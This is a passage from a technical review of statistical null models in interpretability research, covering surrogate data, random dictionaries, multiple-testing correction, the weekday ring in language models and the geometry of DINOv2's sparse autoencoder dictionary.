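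This null is easy to beat if a single coordinate dominates. Suppose an outlier coordinate is 50 units higher in one context than in the other. All the steps between contexts then point along that coordinate, which gives a score near 1. The permutation moves the outlier to a different coordinate in each condition, so the null score is near 0. The result would be highly significant, but it would reflect one coordinate rather than an elaborate arrangement of the task.

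*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) follows 150 short prompts through the layers of three small language models. Its convergence index is the average distance between prompts from different categories minus the average distance within a category. If these distances are 10 and 8, the index is 2. A layer that doubled the length of every activation would raise the distances to 20 and 16 and the index to 4 without changing the relative arrangement. Shuffling the labels gives an index near zero both before and after the doubling, so it can't show whether a rising index means that related prompts are converging or that the vectors are getting longer.

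Pandey and colleagues also shuffled the order of the layers as a control for curvature, which they measure as the angle by which an activation's path turns from one layer to the next. The real paths turned by about 15° to 48° on average. A shuffled path should turn by about 120°, because three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart and so form a nearly equilateral triangle. The real paths are therefore unusually straight compared with this null. A researcher needs to work out what value a null should give, as well as what structure it destroys.

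An untrained network can also serve as a null model. If a pattern appears there too, training isn't needed to produce it. The pattern in the plots of animal words, for example, survived with an untrained output matrix. If the pattern disappears, training matters, but the pattern could still come from a large offset or a few outlier dimensions that training created.

### The maximum-entropy surrogate

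Neuroscientists faced the same problem with recordings from many neurons. Activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated, and similar tasks produce similar activity. Any of these could contribute to a pattern across the population, such as the rotations reported in the motor cortex. Shuffling the time points is a poor control because it destroys the smoothness, so almost any smooth pattern will appear significant against that null.

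Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) instead built artificial recordings, called surrogates, that keep all three kinds of correlation and are otherwise as random as possible. Their method works as follows:

1. Arrange the recordings in a three-way array of times, neurons and conditions. For a language model, these could be layers, coordinates and inputs.
2. Calculate the means and three covariance matrices, one each for times, neurons and conditions.
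3. Find the probability distribution that has these means and covariances on average and the greatest possible entropy (a measure of randomness).
4. Draw many surrogate arrays from this distribution.
5. Run the complete analysis on the real array and on every surrogate, and compare the results.

The mathematics is in the third step. Each covariance matrix has its own principal components, so the total variance divides among combinations of one time component i, one neuron component j and one condition component k. The distribution with the greatest entropy is a normal distribution in which these combinations vary independently, each with variance

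v = 1 / (aᵢ + bⱼ + cₖ)

The numbers a, b and c take whatever values make the totals match the measured covariances.

Suppose there is only one condition, and the two time components have total variances of 3 and 1, as do the two neuron components. In the real recording, the first time component might occur only with the first neuron component, and the second only with the second. The four combinations would then have variances of 3, 0, 0 and 1. The surrogates have the same totals but spread the variance over all four combinations, as 2.37, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.37. A statistic that depends only on the totals is therefore the same for the real recording and the surrogates, but one that depends on how the components are paired can differ.

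Elsayed and Cunningham found that the three kinds of correlation did not fully account for the dynamics in the motor cortex. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* applies the same control to neural activity that follows the end of a sound. A model of interacting neurons fitted the real responses significantly better than it fitted the surrogate data. Both results rule out the simpler correlations as a full explanation, but they do not establish that the proposed model is the only alternative.

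The choice of covariances determines what the test can detect in a neural network. Suppose the activations in one layer are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Surrogates drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance would have about 22% of their points within half a radius of the centre, where the real data have none, so a test for a hole would distinguish the two. If the analysis also rescales every point to length one, the surrogates form a circle too, which is why surrogates have to go through every step of the real analysis.

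Surrogates that match the condition covariance also keep the similarities between inputs. If the inputs are seven items in a cyclic order and the surrogates spread those similarities over many coordinates, PCA will find much the same ring in the surrogates as in the real activations. The real ring then won't be significantly stronger than the surrogate rings. That is the correct result if the claim is that the ring reflects more than resemblance between neighbours, but it doesn't mean that the activations contain no ring.

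A normal distribution is also a poor model of ordinary sparse features. A linear feature that is active on 1% of tokens is zero on most tokens and far from zero on a few, unlike a normally distributed feature with the same variance. Data can therefore differ from this surrogate without containing a *non-linear* feature. A sum of independent sparse features would be a better null for testing non-linearity.

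### Random dictionaries

The last null in the table provides such a sum. To build it, a researcher can draw random atoms from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real atoms and rescale them to length one. Each random atom then takes the weights of one real atom, shuffled across tokens separately for each atom. This keeps how often and how strongly each atom fires but removes any tendency for particular atoms to fire together.

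The covariance has a large effect on how much coherence to expect. For random vectors with mean zero, the average squared cosine is roughly one divided by the participation ratio. A typical cosine is therefore

1 / √(participation ratio)

If atoms were spread evenly across GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two of them would typically have a cosine of 0.04. If the real atoms have a participation ratio of 100, the chance level is 0.1. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 would then seem unusually aligned when compared with random unit vectors, even though it would be ordinary among random vectors with the same covariance as the real atoms.

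*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) measures how well local feature directions fit together across contexts in Llama 3.2 3B, and reports that these measures change strongly when random bases replace the learned ones. This is evidence that the measures depend on the learned directions. But unless the random bases have the same spectrum as the learned ones, differences in anisotropy could cause the change.

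Even a matched random dictionary has not gone through SAE training, so it can't rule out that the training objective merged atoms or spread them along a curve. A stricter test would be to train a new SAE on artificial activations and compare its dictionary with the original. These activations could be covariance-matched vectors, or sums of the real atoms with their weights shuffled across tokens.

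### How 141 hypotheses fared

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an unusually full record of what happens as the nulls get stricter. The study mainly concerns scGPT, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. An automated system built on OpenAI's Codex proposed and tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. One example is that genes that regulate one another lie close together in the model's activations.

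The study used several nulls:

- Shuffle each coordinate separately across genes.
- Shuffle the labels that record which gene regulates which.
- Link each gene to its nearest neighbours in activation space, then rewire the links at random without changing the number of links per gene.
- Shuffle the regulation labels only among gene pairs with similar numbers of links and similar coexpression (how strongly the two genes' activity is correlated across cells).

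To pass the strictest test, a signal had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null it was compared with. About 40 of the 141 hypotheses showed an effect in the expected direction, about 27 passed their main null, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest test. When Kendiukhov ran that test separately by tissue, the signal passed on average in immune tissue but not in either of two lung datasets.

Coexpressed genes are the biological counterpart of words that occur in the same sentences. Kendiukhov used AUROC, the probability that a true regulatory pair scores higher than an unrelated pair, to measure how well the distance between two genes predicted regulation. A distance that follows paths through neighbouring genes had an AUROC 0.017 higher than straight-line distance. Against the coexpression null, the advantage fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

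Even a large effect could fail to beat the null. One combination of biological annotations and geometry raised AUROC by 0.112, one of the largest gains in the study, and did so in all six test groups, but it beat the null in only one of them.

Whether loops were significant depended on the null model. Kendiukhov looked for them with persistent homology, which joins points at ever greater distances and records how long each loop lasts before it fills in. Compared with shuffled coordinates, there were significantly more persistent loops in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for one lung dataset, and in all 12 for the other two datasets. Compared with rewired neighbour links, none of 24 tests was significant.

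Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours and are not a deeper property of the space. But any shape depends in large part on which points are neighbours. Rewiring also links distant genes, and these long links can create many new loops, so a true ring might fail the test too. Running the test on points from a known ring would show whether it can detect one.

### Correcting for many tests

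If none of the 141 hypotheses were true, about seven would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00035. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can miss many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Pandey and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. For 27 of 141 hypotheses to pass, the 27th smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 × 27/141 ≈ 0.0096.

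Kendiukhov reports no correction of either kind across the 141 hypotheses. The study relies instead on the strictest null, held-out genes, and repetition with different datasets and random seeds. Using the strictest null prevents a researcher from choosing a convenient comparison, but it doesn't correct for testing many hypotheses.

Repetition makes a false positive less likely, but the true rate is hard to calculate because the three datasets all went through the same trained model, two of them came from lungs, and the automated system chose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results. If the tests were independent, a false signal would pass all three at the 5% level only once in 8,000 attempts.

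The number of null datasets also limits how small an empirical p-value can be. The loop analysis used 20 shuffles, so the smallest p-value it could obtain by counting is 1/21, or about 0.048. Smaller reported values must depend on an assumption about the shape of the null distribution. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold by counting alone would take at least 2,819 shuffles per hypothesis.

### When the null itself fails

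A null model can be so strict that no real structure could exceed the threshold it sets. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions for moral concepts in language models with random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions was 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

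The cause is the outlier coordinates in Qwen and Llama. Almost every random direction drawn from their covariance points along these coordinates, one way or the other. The formula for a typical cosine agrees fairly well with the measurements:

| Model | Participation ratio, raw | Typical cosine from the formula | Measured 95th percentile | Participation ratio, standardised | Typical cosine from the formula |
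|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 39 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 89 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 94 | 0.10 |

The null correctly indicates that the high cosine between Qwen's directions for "ethics" and "moral" is ordinary in the raw activations. But a real relation between two concepts would look just as ordinary, so "not significant" means only that the test had no power.

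Reblitz-Richardson's main repair is to standardise the activations, then recalculate both the concept directions and the null. The last column shows that a cosine of 0.5 would then stand out in all three models. OLMo serves as a check on the repair. It had no large outlier in this comparison, so its results should be the same before and after, and they were.

The choice of repair can reverse the result. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the direction for refusing a request lay in the subspace of moral concepts. After standardisation, the value for refusal was 0.20, above the 0.10 for the control directions. Removing every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance instead gave 0.21 for refusal, below the 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. When the repairs disagree like this, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the token, since neither answer is trustworthy.

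A positive control, a case where the researcher already knows the structure exists, can reveal that a test has failed even when no outlier is present. At the control token just before OLMo's reply, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured how much of its length lay in the subspace of the remaining moral directions. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. The moral directions should have exceeded that threshold, so a low value for refusal at that token couldn't show that refusal was unrelated to morality.

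Standardisation barely helped, lowering the threshold only to 0.52, because the participation ratio at this token is low (14.7). A three-dimensional subspace should contain about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of the length of a random vector, so even unrelated directions overlap with it considerably. Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral directions as projecting less than random ones. Since 0.557 is the 95th percentile and 0.45 is the typical value expected by chance, it would be more accurate to call the moral directions indistinguishable from random ones.

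The test can still be useful when the participation ratio is low. The corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a standardised ratio of 12.8, but its positive control passed, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.48. The positive control is therefore a better guide than the participation ratio to whether the test is useful.

All this evidence comes from one author's research programme on four models. The saturated null appeared in two of them, and the failed positive control in one. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the paper includes only failures that someone noticed, so it can't show how often such checks miss a problem. The link between outliers and saturation is better supported than any estimate of how often these failures occur, because the link follows from the covariance.

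### An order of work

The cheapest checks should come first, since their results determine which null is suitable. Each step allows a slightly stronger claim.

1. Record the layer, the tokens and whether the vectors come from before or after a normalisation layer. Then repeat the analysis at neighbouring layers and on other tokens. Reblitz-Richardson found a difference of 1.03 between Llama and OLMo in one measure of refusal at layer 16, but only 0.26 at layer 12, before Llama had settled on its answer. After this step, a researcher can say that the pattern exists in particular vectors at a particular place.

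2. Measure the cosine between random pairs, the largest coordinate's share of the variance and the participation ratio. Compare the ratio with its value after shuffling each coordinate across inputs, because a fixed threshold can mislead. With 64 inputs, for example, the ratio can't exceed 63 in any model. Next, centre and standardise the activations, and separately try removing the outlier coordinates. If the pattern survives both repairs, a shared offset or a few dominant coordinates don't explain it.

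3. Check the effect of vector length by comparing raw and rescaled vectors and by testing whether the pattern follows length. For a curve, compare vectors from both sides of the normalisation layer and try to straighten the arc. A pattern that passes is not just a by-product of rescaling or of differences in length.

4. Choose a null that keeps the simplest properties that might explain the pattern, and put it through the same selection, clustering and plotting steps as the real data. Include a positive control and correct for the number of patterns tested. A researcher can then say that the structure goes beyond those properties, and should name them. "Beyond the mean and covariance" is a much more useful claim than "significant".

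5. Repeat the analysis with a second featuriser that makes different assumptions, such as a block-sparse method or matching pursuit after a standard SAE. If both find the pattern, it is less likely to come from one training objective. Two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty are weaker evidence because they can share a bias.

6. Change the activations and observe the output, using random directions with the same length and, where possible, the same variance as a control. When Reblitz-Richardson pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along a "harm" direction, no reply flipped between compliance and refusal. At the 95th percentile, random directions of the same length flipped 61% of borderline replies at one strength and 83% at double that strength. A count of flipped replies would therefore have been meaningless without the control. If the chosen directions have a specific effect that random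 ones lack, the network uses information in that subspace. To claim that it uses the *shape*, a researcher also has to change the shape while keeping the information, for example by replacing a curve with an equally readable straight line.

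## The weekday ring tested against simpler explanations

The ring of weekdays is the best-studied candidate for a feature manifold, a curve or surface that activations trace as some quantity varies. Researchers have made four claims about it: that the days lie close to a plane, that they are in calendar order, that models use the ring to compute, and that positions between two days are meaningful. A simple explanation could defeat one of these claims without affecting the others.

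### How the ring was found

Engels and colleagues took an existing SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and sorted its roughly 25,000 atoms into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's atoms alone, leaving out tokens on which none of those atoms fired. They then computed the separability and mixture indices in the plane formed by each consecutive pair of the first five principal components.

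Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the indices moved the weekdays to 8th and the months to 105th. They had already picked out all three by eye after looking through about 500 clusters.

They also trained an SAE with 65,536 atoms on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, and cut the links with a cosine below 0.5. This left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected around 2,000 of them and again found rings of days and months, but no other clear case.

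A high rank is weaker evidence for a ring than it seems. If the days form seven tight, equal-sized clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, the mutual information between the two coordinates is at least about 1.95 bits, however one rotates the axes. Seven such clusters scattered at random over the plane would typically score higher, about 2.5 bits, because a single coordinate is then usually enough to identify the day. The mixture index doesn't separate the two cases either, since a line can pass through two of the seven clusters in both. The indices can help rule out a pair of independent features, but the evidence for a ring has to come from the order of the days.

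### Why the calendar order matters

If a network represented the days as seven equally distinct items, no single plane would capture the most variance, so noise would determine which plane PCA ranked first and how the days were arranged in it. Seven days can be arranged in a ring in 6!/2 = 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so the calendar order would appear by chance in about one plane in 360.

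Engels and colleagues looked at four planes per cluster, which raises the chance of a random match to about 1.1%. But they found the calendar order in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At that rate, if each model arranged the days at random, all three would match the calendar about once in 729,000 attempts. This rules out chance, but not a shared cause such as the tendency of neighbouring days to appear in similar sentences.

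A shared offset can't create the ring, because PCA subtracts it. A single outlier coordinate would spread the days along a line. Two outlier coordinates could spread them across a plane, but there is no obvious reason they would put the days in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues rescaled every Mistral activation to length 64 before passing it to their SAE. Rescaling could turn a filled cloud into a ring if most of each vector's length lay in the plane of the days, but it wouldn't put the days in order, and it would leave all the points at nearly the same distance from the centre. In GPT-2, that distance varies with a general "intensity", so the days form something closer to a cone.

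The SAE's selection of tokens can't be the whole explanation either. The plain PCA check on Mistral and Llama used no SAE, and the circle still appeared in the top two components at many layers.

### How flat the ring is

The claim that the days lie in a plane needs more qualification than the claim about their order. A flat, regular ring has a participation ratio of 2, while seven equally distinct items have a ratio of 6. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) measured this ratio for the average activations of the seven days in two larger models, at the day token about three quarters of the way through the network. It was 4.8 in Gemma-31B and 5.0 in Qwen-27B.

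With those ratios, a plane can hold at most about 57% of the variance between the days in Gemma and 54% in Qwen. If the days were all equally distinct, the limit would be 33%. The days in these two models are therefore closer to seven separate points than to a flat ring, although days more steps apart in the week still tend to be less similar. The rank correlation between the dissimilarity of two days and the number of steps between them was 0.59 in Gemma and 0.77 in Qwen.

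The variance outside the plane may be structure rather than noise. Prieto and colleagues also found that, in their small autoencoders trained on Wikipedia word records, the months form a circle that rises and falls along a third component. A two-dimensional plot of the days or months therefore shows only part of their arrangement, though that part contains the calendar order.

### Rings that follow the prompt

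David and Fomin's main experiments concern a different ring. They told models that the calendar had been redefined, gave them a scrambled order of the days, and asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" They read the activation at the last token of the prompt and averaged it for each day over many queries. After subtracting the mean of the seven averages, they compared the cosines between days with the distances in each calendar.

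In Gemma-31B, the arrangement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scrambled order and −0.03 with the ordinary one. In Qwen-27B, the correlations were 0.67 and −0.01. In the smaller Qwen-9B, the arrangement mostly followed the ordinary order, with correlations of 0.10 for the scrambled order and 0.44 for the ordinary one.

The raw cosines differ only slightly. In Gemma-31B, days that were neighbours in the scrambled order had an average cosine of 0.986, compared with 0.979 for neighbours in the ordinary week. If the shared mean supplies about 98% of each vector's squared length, subtracting it multiplies differences in cosine by about 50, so the gap of 0.007 becomes about 0.35. Centring therefore magnified a difference that was already present in the raw vectors.

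David and Fomin ran two controls on this result:

- *Relabelling.* A fixed arrangement might fit whatever order the experimenter declares. They therefore scored the same days in both contexts against both orders. With the scrambled calendar, the scores were 0.84 for the scrambled order and −0.04 for the ordinary one. With the ordinary calendar, they were −0.10 and 0.87. Of all 5,040 ways to assign the days to positions, the declared order tied with 14 others for the best fit to the scrambled context. Thirteen of those ties are unavoidable, because rotating or reversing a ring doesn't change it.
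- *Shared offset.* They shuffled the day labels among the averaged vectors 2,000 times for each of ten scrambled orders. All ten results were significant in both models, with p at most 0.005 in Gemma and 0.008 in Qwen. With only seven days, p can't fall much below 0.003, since 14 of the 5,040 assignments describe the same ring.

Like any label shuffle, the second control only tests for a lucky match. The centring had already removed the shared offset.

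A scrambled calendar is very unlikely to appear in the training text, so similarities between sentences about weekdays can't explain this ring. The model must have built or rearranged it using the prompt. The co-occurrence explanation of the original ring could still be right, because the activations at the day token itself follow the ordinary calendar, and the scrambled order appears only towards the end of the sentence.

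Hesitation over the answer can't fully explain the last-token ring. It could contribute, because a model that is unsure between neighbours in the stated list would have similar activations for them. But the scrambled order still led the ordinary one by 0.41 to 0.52 when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story.

### What models use the plane for

To test whether models use the original ring, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. (Their scores on the equivalent month problems were 125 and 143 out of 144.) The intervention worked as follows:

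1. Collect the activations at the day token and keep their top five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe that maps each activation to its day's position on an ideal circle.
3. To change Monday to Thursday, move the activation to Thursday's ideal position and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.
4. Compare the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that Thursday would give.

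In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt that contained Thursday. Since everything outside the plane was set to its average, the plane must have supplied the day's identity.

The fitted circle is weaker evidence for the ring, because a probe with five components is flexible. If the days were equally distinct and the components covered five of the six directions in which the days differ, a probe could on average fit five sixths of the variance of *any* circular order. A useful control would be to fit the probe to a circle with the days in scrambled order and repeat the intervention.

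Engels and colleagues also used the plane from Mistral's weekday cluster, which they had found without the arithmetic prompts. They still fitted a circle within this plane, but a linear map of a plane can only stretch, rotate or flip a ring, not reorder its points. At layer 8, the new answer's score was on average 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. These gaps correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

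The plane from the SAE also transferred better between layers. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane still put the new answer 2.32 ahead, while the ordinary probe left the two answers almost level. In another test, they moved Mistral's activations to points up to twice the ring's radius from its centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

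These interventions show that the models read the starting day from the plane, but not that they add days by rotating around the ring. The results are therefore compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition. A separate mechanism could do the adding, since Engels and colleagues found that attention copies the day to the final token and later MLPs then calculate the answer.

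A swap experiment by David and Fomin also separates the identity of a day from the order of the days. They replaced one day's activation with another's in the middle layers of Gemma-31B and asked for the next day. The model always gave the day that followed the replacement in the prompt's calendar, whether scrambled or ordinary. A fixed turn around the ordinary ring couldn't produce the scrambled answers. But they replaced the entire activation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the plane.

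### Smooth changes near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make the stronger claim that the curved shape itself governs a model's behavior. They studied layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations of all questions with the same *answer* and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

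A second curve, drawn through the model's average output probabilities, also forms a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on one day and much of the rest on the neighbouring days. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the first curve and 0.89 with straight-line distances between the activations.

They also steered the model, changing its activations step by step and recording the output. Steering along the activation curve from Tuesday to Friday moved the probability through Wednesday and Thursday, while steering along a straight line tended to make it jump between days that aren't neighbours. On average, the outputs were much closer to the natural output curve when steering followed the activation curve (0.34, against 0.93 for the straight line, where zero means they lie on the output curve).

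Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the procedure, searching for activations that would produce the outputs along the second curve. These activations lay closer to the first curve than a straight path did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42).

The way the curves were built could explain much of this agreement. Suppose both spaces contained seven points, all equally far apart. If closed curves joined them in calendar order, distances along each curve would be proportional to the number of steps, and the correlation would be 1. Steering along such a curve would also visit every day in turn, while a straight line between two of the points would miss the others. Repeating the experiment with curves that visit the days in a scrambled order would show how much the calendar ring contributes.

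In the same model, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. They take this and similar results for other concepts as evidence that the curves influence behaviour.

But smooth outputs don't require meaningful positions between the days. A language model turns scores into probabilities with a smooth function (the softmax). If Wednesday's score goes steadily from 5 above Thursday's to 5 below it, Wednesday's share of their combined probability falls smoothly from 99% through 50% to 1%. When steering happens close to the output, few layers remain that could make this gradual change sudden.

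### Steps when the steering starts earlier

*Spokes, not a Ring* tests this by steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2 instead. The main prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The researchers moved the activation of the day token around a fitted ring at constant speed and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in the arcs between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer.

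The choice of prompts doesn't fully explain the different results. With Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, steering the day token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. These interventions differ in token as well as layer, since the day token represents the day in the question and the answer position represents the day the model is about to name. The smooth curve and the stepped ring are different sets of vectors, so smoothness in one doesn't show that the other is continuous.

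The researchers also measured how strongly a tiny change to the layer-2 activation affects layer 28. In earlier work, this sensitivity was often low around naturally occurring activations. In Llama, they found seven minima, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Overall | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | A random direction outside the days' subspace |
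|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The difference is large only along the ring. Overall, it is just 12% in Llama and nearly absent in GPT-2 XL, so the evidence for seven spokes is much stronger in the two larger models. The paper also acknowledges uncertainty about whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

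The steps could simply reflect the vocabulary, which contains seven day names and nothing in between. To check this, the researchers removed all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output before computing the probabilities. The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern. The day names therefore amplify the steps but don't fully explain them.

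### What lies between the days

If the ring represented continuous time, the hours of a day should spread over an arc of about 51° (360°/7). Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* reports the same kind of shift for clock times in Llama, but the shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Even with the largest shift in both directions, a whole day would cover less than 13°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the information about the hour lay outside the plane, in a direction 88° from it.

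Steering led to the same conclusion. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway along the arc to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along an "early to late" direction off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model can therefore use time-of-day information, but not when it is encoded as a position along the arc.

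Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre but mostly stayed on the spoke of one day or the other. This is clearest for days two or three steps apart. The test is weakest for the arcs between adjacent days, which matter most, because those days' spokes were too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly.

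Natural text is a broader test, and its result depends on a correction. The researchers took about 33,000 web excerpts that end in the name of a day and projected the final activations onto the plane of the ring. The activations for each day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is equal in all directions, the midpoint between two neighbouring days is about one standard deviation from each, so the raw activations fill the arcs between days.

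To find out why, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, which puts the midpoints almost three standard deviations away, and seven separate clusters appeared. The subtraction removes any shift that the context applies equally to all seven days. It wouldn't remove a rotation around the ring, because rotating seven evenly spaced points leaves their mean unchanged. Context therefore mainly shifts the whole ring rather than moving days along it.

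Together, these tests make it unlikely that Llama has a continuous weekday variable, but they don't rule out other meanings for the arcs. They also don't show that other rings and curves are discrete, because days come in seven named values and the paper leaves continuous quantities such as colour for future work.

There is also some evidence that the arc between two neighbouring points can have a meaning. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. "Weekend" could be an eighth discrete state, or the model may be able to place a word between two days when its meaning covers both. Measuring whether sensitivity also dips at "weekend", and steering a model to that point from Saturday or Sunday, would help decide between these explanations.

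## The DINOv2 dictionary and the Minkowski hypothesis

The weekday ring is a claim about seven points. A recent claim about DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, is much broader, because it concerns the shape of all the activations in a layer. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on DINOv2 and found several patterns that don't fit a picture of sparse, nearly orthogonal features. They proposed that each activation is instead a sum of points from several convex shapes, and called this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. (A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

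### A dictionary more coherent than random directions

DINOv2 cuts an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and adds a summary token and four "register" tokens. This gives 261 activations per image, each with 768 coordinates. The SAE has 32,000 atoms and uses about eight per token. It explained more than 88% of the variance on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Each atom has to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 128,000 cluster centres). Fel and colleagues chose this constraint to make the atoms more consistent between training runs. It also makes the atoms share much of the activations' shape, so if the activations vary mainly in a few directions, the atoms usually will too.

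They compared the atoms with two artificial dictionaries of the same size. One contained random directions, and the largest cosine among its 512 million pairs should be about 0.21. The other approximated a Grassmannian frame, an arrangement that spreads vectors as far apart as possible, and its largest cosine was 0.066. Most pairs of trained atoms were nearly orthogonal, but many more were strongly aligned than in either baseline, and some were almost opposite. The trained dictionary's singular values, which measure how far its atoms extend in each direction, also fell off much faster.

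Neither baseline matches the covariance of the activations, so anisotropy could account for much of the difference. If the activations had a participation ratio of 100, a dictionary of random vectors with the same covariance would contain more than a million pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.3, while the baseline of random directions would almost certainly contain none. The singular values of the covariance-matched dictionary would also fall off quickly.

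Fel and colleagues themselves suggest that the SAE, which minimises squared error, may put more atoms where the activations vary most. They did not test this against a baseline of random averages of cluster centres, weighted like the trained atoms and rescaled to length one. They describe the dictionary as starting at random and becoming more coherent during training. But under their constraint, even untrained atoms would be averages of real activations, so random directions are the wrong starting point for the comparison.

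They also speculate that the last LayerNorm contributes, because its gain stretches the activations into an ellipsoid. The size of this effect depends on how unequal the gains are. Suppose the activations covered the sphere evenly before the gain. If half the gains were 1 and half 3, the participation ratio would fall only from 768 to 468, and the typical cosine would rise from 0.036 to 0.046. If eight gains were 10 and the rest 1, the ratio would fall to 30 and the typical cosine would rise to 0.18. Reading the gains from the trained model would show which case is closer, and dividing them out before training a new SAE would test the conjecture.

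Covariance alone probably doesn't explain the nearly opposite pairs, such as the atoms for white and black shirts, or for a person on the left and on the right. Fel and colleagues interpret each pair as the two ends of one axis, which seems right. An ordinary linear feature would be enough to produce such a pair. The SAE can't give an atom a negative weight, so a feature that takes both signs needs two atoms. The tightly aligned pairs could come from atoms merging and tiling during SAE training.

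Three atoms, for the left, right and bottom of the image, fire across the whole dataset. They conflict with the idea that every feature is sparse, but not with linearity. Position occupies about two dimensions in DINOv2's final layers, and covering a plane with non-negative weights takes at least three atoms.

Whether coherence counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends partly on how the hypothesis is defined. Fel and colleagues include near-orthogonality in their definition, so any coherent dictionary departs from it. Under Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's definition, a network can read out two linear features exactly even if their directions have a cosine of 0.8. Costa and colleagues found very different cosines in standard and matching-pursuit dictionaries for the same DINOv2 activations, so coherence also depends on the type of SAE.

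### Atoms chosen for the same task

Fel and colleagues also looked at which atoms matter for classifying images, segmentation (assigning each patch to an object or surface) and estimating depth. They used a linear probe for each task and scored each atom by multiplying its average weight by its dot product with the probe's weight vectors. The 100 highest-scoring atoms for each task were more similar to one another than random atoms from the dictionary were, and their eigenvalues fell off faster, especially for segmentation and depth. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that each task uses its own low-dimensional subspace.

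Comparing with random atoms from the same dictionary controls for the dictionary's anisotropy, but not for how the atoms being compared with them were chosen. Atoms with a large dot product with the same vector share a component along it. If 32,000 atoms were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, the 100 closest to a given vector would have an average cosine of about 0.11 with it, and therefore about 0.11² ≈ 0.012 with one another, which would be hard to notice. If the atoms filled only 100 dimensions, these cosines would be about 0.30 and 0.09. Selection therefore has a much larger effect in an anisotropic dictionary.

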